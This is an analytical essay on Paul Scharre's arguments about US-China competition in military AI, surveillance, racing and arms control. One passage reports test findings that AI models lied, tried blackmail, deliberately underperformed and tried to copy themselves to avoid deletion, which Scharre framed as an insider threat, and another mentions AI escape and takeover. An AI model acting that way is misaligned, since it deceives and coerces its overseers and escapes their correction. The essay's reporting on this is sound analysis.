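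The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify objects in drone video, and Google was one of the contractors. Thousands of Google employees protested, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract. According to Scharre, military leaders panicked because they expected to lose access to the best technology. The Pentagon then courted the industry and published ethical principles for its use of AI. By 2023 all the major technology companies, including Google, were working with the military again.

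Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system combines intelligence from many sources in one display and now includes large language models. American forces used AI to rank targets and plan strikes in the war with Iran from February to April 2026. Scharre says this was probably the first significant use of large language models on the battlefield.

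### Impressive and easy to fool

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of a contest for AI pilots in simulated dogfights. A little-known company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin and then an experienced F-16 pilot. Scharre gave the score against the pilot as "fifteen to zero" in his Council on Foreign Relations interview, but DARPA (2020) reported five straight wins. He was most impressed that Heron's program won by firing as the two aircraft raced towards each other head-on. The chance to take this shot lasts a split second, and the Air Force bans it in training because it is too dangerous for people to attempt.

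The simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft's sensors can't always provide. The Marines who somersaulted past a person-detector exploited a similar gap between test conditions and real ones. An enemy will look for such gaps, so a commander can learn little from a high contest score about whether to rely on the system.

Mistakes can also undo adoption, because a military that fields AI quickly but can't trust it may stop using it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. After the second incident, the military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion, Scharre writes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026).

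### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is mostly about speed. It set up a "barrier removal board" that meets monthly and can waive any restriction not written into law. Officials who refuse a colleague's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. The department has given three million people access to language models, and over a million have tried them. The second figure is encouraging but crude, since it includes people who logged in only once. Scharre wants the Pentagon to track regular use, available computing power, and whether AI makes the work faster or more accurate.

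By March the Pentagon was in open conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models it used. The Pentagon wanted to be able to put the models to "any lawful use", while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets entirely on their own. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Over 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the same demands, and in April more than 600 Google employees asked Google to keep its AI out of classified work altogether.

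In his March essay, Scharre called it "a fallacy" to think that policies or worries about ethics were holding back adoption. He blamed slow bureaucracies and purchasing, and military cultures that resist change. The Navy, for instance, passed up a stealthy combat drone that would have let its carriers strike much further away. It chose a drone that refuels crewed fighters instead, and Scharre thinks it did so to protect pilots' jobs.

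Scharre's diagnosis fits the years before 2026, when compliance costs and lost contracts were the main problems. It fits the Anthropic dispute less well, because that disagreement about ethics put the military's access to a leading model at risk. By June Scharre was giving the industry more weight, writing that the Pentagon had mismanaged the crisis and could not risk alienating the engineers. The two views are compatible, since the Pentagon's internal rules may slow adoption very little while a dispute with its suppliers over those rules slows it a great deal.

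### What is a year's lead worth?

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that American laboratories might be six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that this lead "means nothing" when the US military is "charitably" five years behind the frontier, and perhaps ten.

Suppose an American company releases a model in 2026 and a Chinese company matches it in 2027. If the US military takes six years to put the American model to use, it will be using it in 2032. If the PLA takes five years with the Chinese model, it will also be using it in 2032, and the United States will have lost its one-year lead. If the PLA takes six years, the United States will still be a year ahead.

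The lead therefore gives the United States a one-year advantage, but a one-year difference in adoption would cancel it. The American date is 2032 however far behind the Chinese company is, so a longer lead in models helps the United States only by delaying China, whereas faster adoption improves American forces.

The argument is weakest for cyberattacks, where a new model can be useful within days. Scharre himself wants companies to hold back their most dangerous models so that defenders get a head start. The estimate of five to ten years may also be out of date for some uses, because American planners were using language models in a war little more than three years after ChatGPT came out.

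In June Scharre wrote that the United States had "until recently" held an edge in using AI for intelligence and planning, but that China's military would have access to equally good models within months. By his own argument, access alone shouldn't end that edge, because China's military would also have to learn to use the models.

### Can the PLA adopt AI faster?

Scharre has consistently called the contest even. China has copied some American remedies, including a rapid-response group in Shenzhen that Chinese commentators compared to the Pentagon's technology-buying office in Silicon Valley. The Chinese officers he has spoken to are sceptical of AI and want humans to supervise it. But he worries that the PLA might field unreliable systems because it feels behind, or because Xi Jinping has ordered it to.

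Chinese sources describe obstacles that US officials would recognise. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET read journal articles by Chinese defence experts. Many of the experts thought the PLA was not ready for military AI because of poor military data, weak networks and sensors, and too little testing. They may exaggerate these problems to win funding, but they have little reason to invent them. Corruption in purchasing is another obstacle. Li Shangfu, who ran the PLA's equipment department before becoming defence minister, lost his post in 2023, and the Communist Party expelled him for bribery the next year.

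A 2025 CSET study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards found many newer, private companies selling to the PLA alongside the state-owned arms makers. The contracts don't show whether soldiers can use what the PLA buys, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. The United States has much more practice at planning real operations with AI. China is better placed to make cheap drones, since the Chinese company DJI dominates the market for small hobby drones. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying only 50,000.

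### Ding's alternative

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding agrees with Scharre that being first is overrated, but looks at the whole economy rather than the armed forces. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology changes the balance of power when it spreads through many industries and raises productivity over decades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and mass production, helped by its many mechanical engineers. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which used computers more widely.

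Ding thinks the number of ordinary engineers who can apply a technology in a factory, a bank or a hospital matters most. If he is right, counting NeurIPS authors measures the wrong group, and a visa policy that admits only star researchers would miss most of the benefit. He has also argued that China is much worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, which would favour the United States.

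Sources disagree about the size of the wider workforce. The AI Index reports more AI talent in the United States than in any other country, but the data firm Digital Science, cited by The Economist, counts more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Nearly half of the researchers in China are students. If Ding is right, the first jobs these students take will matter more than where the best few hundred of them earn their doctorates.

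## Repression and the argument over racing China

Scharre thinks AI helps autocrats keep power at home, but he doubts that it gives autocracies an advantage over democracies. The two claims need separate evidence, because a government that is good at stopping protests can still be bad at most other things.

### Watching more people with fewer watchers

By Scharre's count, about half the world's surveillance cameras are in China, nearly five times as many per person as in the rest of the world. Monitoring the footage used to take many police officers, but software that recognises faces and number plates can now do much of that work. Scharre argues that this software lets a state watch people at a scale and with a precision that human watchers could never manage.

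Scharre's most extreme case is Xinjiang, the region where China has imprisoned large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Police checkpoints there scan people's faces and bodies, and knives carry QR codes so that the police can track them. He told 80,000 Hours that elsewhere in China, the police can ask why someone has booked a hotel room in their own city. He estimated that there were 200 cameras in Tiananmen Square, and concluded that the Communist Party wants people to see them so that a protest never starts.

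Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and automation could also remove this check on dictators. Scharre suggests that with enough autonomous weapons, some of the governments that fell in eastern Europe in 1989 might have survived. In the book, he warns that AI risks "locking in authoritarianism". When asked in the 80,000 Hours interview whether such a regime could become permanent, he said he didn't know.

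At least at first, Xinjiang added police as it installed much of this technology, which fits poorly with the idea that surveillance saves labour. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 advertisements for security jobs there in the year from August 2016.

### What happened to protests

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Andrew Kao and three of the economists who studied Chinese police contracts, examines whether facial recognition affects protests. It matches 9,267 reported incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest.

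The economists used weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy more of the technology where they expect trouble, which makes a simple comparison between places misleading. Some weather brings people onto the streets, regardless of police budgets. In places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, the same weather led to less unrest than elsewhere. Companies that won contracts produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years and became more likely to export.

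This is good evidence for Scharre's first claim, but the study takes its incidents from news reports, so it will overstate the effect if places that buy cameras also get better at keeping protests out of the news. The data also end before the largest test, in November 2022, when a deadly fire in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, set off protests against COVID restrictions there and in many other cities. The cameras did not prevent the protests, even in Xinjiang, the most closely watched region of the country, but police later used phone data and facial recognition to find participants.

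Language models extend the same methods to text. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples written for a model meant to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Older filters search for banned words, so people get around them with puns and hints, which a language model is more likely to detect.

Chinese chatbots also censor their own answers. For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent and Baidu's 32 percent, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also withheld answers when asked in English, which suggests that developers restricted them on purpose, rather than that the models simply learned from a censored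 web. Developers abroad can undo some of this in open-weight models, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but most users will never try.

### Exporting cameras and laws

Chinese surveillance and policing technology is in use in at least 80 countries, according to a count by the political scientist Sheena Greitens that Scharre cites. Ecuador's network of more than 4,000 cameras feeds both the police and the domestic intelligence service. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents.

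The count of 80 is a better measure of sales than of repression, because the buyers include Germany. Scharre worries more about the export of laws. China has held training sessions on internet policy with officials from over 30 countries, and restrictive laws followed soon after Chinese engagement in Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. Those governments may have sought the training because they already wanted the laws. Scharre writes that China "is not foisting their model on an unwilling world", and he accepts that its companies mainly want to make money.

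About half of advanced democracies also use AI surveillance, and American companies such as IBM and Palantir have sold it abroad. Scharre argues that legal checks set democracies apart. When border officers scanned his face at Dulles airport near Washington, a screen showed that they would keep American citizens' data for 12 hours, and anyone who objects can sue. Such checks need constant defending, though, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance of Americans suggests.

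### Can a dictator trust the data?

Scharre grants that authoritarian governments can move faster. China closed down early in the pandemic and contained the virus while Americans argued. But it kept its Zero COVID policy long after the policy became destructive. He calls authoritarian systems "very brittle", because everyone ends up giving whatever answer the leadership wants.

AI could make that problem worse. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that it can give rulers a false picture of their own society. A government might train a model on social media posts and officials' reports to find out where people are unhappy. But people who know they are being watched hide their complaints, and officials leave out bad news. The model's output therefore shows little discontent, and the government keeps a policy that people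 dislike. In a democracy, elections and newspapers are more likely to expose the error. Farrell, Newman and Wallace think AI damages democracies too, by worsening polarisation.

Scharre gives a Cold War example of the same fault. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. KGB officers were rewarded for sending in reports, so they sent in bogus ones, a problem that a better computer would not have solved.

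This is consistent with *AI-tocracy*, because AI may keep a government in power while making it govern worse. Cameras help the police identify protesters and break up a protest. But the fear cameras create makes people less likely to say what they think of the government's policies, which the government needs to know to avoid protests.

Scharre doesn't treat the outcome as settled. He thinks China has so far combined an open economy with tight control, though Xi Jinping now puts control first. The usual theory is that autocrats must choose between the two, because an open economy loosens their control and tight control stifles growth.

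### From repression to leadership

Scharre's call for the United States to lead in AI rests partly on his claim that AI strengthens repression and that China spreads both the tools and the laws for it. He thinks democracies need enough influence to promote different rules, and that this influence comes from leading in the technology. Without it, he warns in a passage quoted by Siddarth, democracies risk "a creeping tide of techno-authoritarianism".

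The argument for racing China is weakest in assuming that the country that leads in AI will write the rules for it. American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, yet Chinese companies remain the main suppliers of AI surveillance. A police chief in Nairobi choosing cameras cares about their price and the cheap loans Beijing offers, which a better American chatbot doesn't affect. Europe leads in neither chips nor models, but it wrote the data-protection law that others copy. Scharre reports that Chinese lawyers he met used it as the starting point for discussing a consumer privacy law.

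Scharre also admits in the book that democracies have no model of their own for how governments should use facial recognition. Siddarth, who directs a research group called the Collective Intelligence Project, thinks the book falls short here. Scharre calls for a positive agenda for governing AI, she argues, but says little about the power of a few companies, lost jobs or how citizens could take part. Her proposals include an international body to track AI's effects on society, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Her objection is serious, because a country deciding how its police may use cameras needs a model law more than faster chips.

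Peter McCluskey's *Book review* is harsher. About a quarter of the book lists ways in which China oppresses people, and McCluskey suspects that Scharre wants to talk Americans into a war. The book's recommendations, on chips, visas and military purchasing, don't support that suspicion. McCluskey is more convincing in saying that oppression inside China doesn't by itself justify confronting China. Scharre needs the argument about exports to connect the two, and that argument supports competing over cameras and laws much better than competing over everything.

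### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argues that the United States and China are not in an AI arms race. He says academics use the term when two rivals drive each other to above-normal military spending, as Britain and Germany did when they built battleships before the First World War. A Bloomberg analysis put AI at about 1 percent of American defence spending. "That is not even a priority," he told the Carnegie Council. The figure is a few years old but has held up fairly well. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems out of about $960 billion, or 1.4 percent.

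Yet Scharre also describes a race to lead in AI and "write the rules of the next century". Siddarth replies that avoiding the label changes little, because competition still pushes governance aside. The 1 percent figure doesn't refute this, since private companies pay for most AI development and Scharre agrees that they are racing one another. A country could therefore rush out an unsafe model without raising its defence spending.

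Even within the armed forces, Scharre's definition of an arms race leaves out something he worries about, which he calls "a dangerous arms race in speed". If one side lets machines choose targets because they are faster, the other may feel forced to do the same, however bad the machines' decisions are. Neither side would need a larger budget to compete in this way.

### Why racing might be self-defeating

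The safety critics mostly worry about a race to general AI, which could do nearly any intellectual work, and then to superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American talk of such a race rests on thin evidence about China's aims and could create the race by making caution look like surrender.

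Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue more formally in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that anyone who thinks superintelligence is worth racing for must believe it would be enormously powerful. But if it is that powerful, a rival may go to war to stop a country from getting it, the country may lose control of it, and whoever controls it may no longer need to answer to voters. They conclude that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if the other does too.

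The table gives made-up values for one country's outcomes in such a dilemma.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 1 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. If winning the race alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*p* and is better whatever the rival does. So the argument depends on whether the winner would be glad it had won, and that depends largely on whether it could control what it had built.

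The argument for racing also depends on what China is doing. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, argues that China's policymakers are focused on using AI across the economy rather than on building general AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this view, since it aims to get AI agents and devices into 70 percent use by 2027. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that general AI is his company's goal, and the government could change its priorities before its rivals found out.

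The usual reply is that if the US slowed down alone, China would take the lead. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, said a moratorium would lose the country its edge, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Simple arithmetic gives this view some support. If American laboratories halved their pace and Chinese ones kept theirs, an eight-month lead would vanish in 16 months. In practice Chinese laboratories would probably slow down too, because they learn partly from American models, so the lead would last longer. The reply is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against a joint pause or against using a few months of the lead for safety tests.

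### How Scharre's view of advanced AI has changed

In the book, Scharre wrote that a science-fiction robot uprising was not something to fear, "or at least not anytime soon". McCluskey asked when we should worry about minds smarter than ours, if not now, and thought Scharre never imagined AI taking over jobs it couldn't already do.

By December 2025 Scharre was calling it "kind of bonkers" to doubt that general AI could transform society within a few decades. Things he had expected around 2040 were already happening. He was most afraid that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. He found that colleagues who were willing to spend months gaming out a nuclear war dismissed an escaped AI as something from a film. He partly sympathized, because writers on superintelligence often skip over physical limits and exactly how an AI would take control.

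Writing for CNAS in March 2026, Scharre went further and warned that an AI system might secretly work against its own user or developer. In tests, models had lied, tried blackmail, deliberately performed badly and attempted to copy themselves to avoid deletion. He called such scheming "a new kind of insider threat" for armed forces, which would need new ways to check for it.

Scharre's advice changed less than his forecast. In the same essay, he says the United States must adopt AI faster and keep it under human control. Those aims are compatible for software that sorts satellite pictures, but if a system might deceive the people testing it, faster adoption leaves them less time to discover the deception. If Scharre takes the scheming evidence seriously, he should value winning the race less, which would bring him closer to Katzke and Futerman than he has acknowledged.

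### The agreements he would sign

Scharre thinks a complete ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic because no major military power supports one and Ukraine may need them. He prefers narrower rules that armed forces might accept.

Scharre would start with human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 1983 a new Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. An automated system would have followed its programming. A modern AI might reason better, but nobody has data from real surprise attacks to train or test it on.

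He would also explore a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, while allowing those that target objects such as tanks and radars. A soldier can abandon a tank, but "you can't stop being a person". Armed forces would also give up less, since a human operator can usually keep up with targets on foot. The war in Ukraine makes such a ban harder to negotiate, because jamming cuts the link between operators and the drones they use to hunt soldiers.

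Scharre's third proposal covers peacetime encounters in which an unmanned boat or aircraft might behave unexpectedly near a rival's forces. The United States and the Soviet Union set rules for their ships and aircraft in the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972. A similar agreement could specify how autonomous craft will behave and how each side will explain itself after a collision. Scharre doesn't expect such an agreement to hold once a war starts.

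All of these promises are hard to check. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no country will let a rival read its nuclear software. Scharre replies that a promise needs little checking if a country would keep it anyway. The United States gave up biological weapons because they were too dangerous to use, whatever other countries did. This argument works well for nuclear launches but not for a slowdown in AI, because a country that wants to hold back only if its rival does needs to know whether the rival has.

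### Where the talks stand

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Xi and Donald Trump reached a broader agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on 20 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Since the 1980s, American warships have had defences that can shoot down missiles by themselves once the crew switches them on, and if switching them on counts as involvement, the agreement forbids very little.

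Scharre wants Russia to join the nuclear pledge, and Trump, Xi and Putin are at least talking. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported deals on energy and nuclear risks the day before Bessent spoke.

The September summit in Washington produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". According to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That comes close to Scharre's third proposal, although it only provides a way to talk after an accident, not rules for avoiding one.

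Neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced similar views. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe the underlying problem as AI moving too fast for most institutions, including governments, to keep up. But Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, found both leaders uninterested in a slowdown before the summit. In November Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) showed them still far apart in public.

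In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry objected, a reaction Stan (2026) summarizes in the title *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. From an American point of view, the chip controls support the slowdown, because a longer lead gives American companies more time to slow down. From Beijing, the combination looks like a plan to force China to slow down while America does so voluntarily. Chip controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they give China less reason to join in.

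A joint slowdown would need something that both sides can measure. Computing power is the obvious candidate, since data centres are hard to hide. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the most powerful models. But by Jared Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations than that to train, so a treaty with the same limit would not have covered them.
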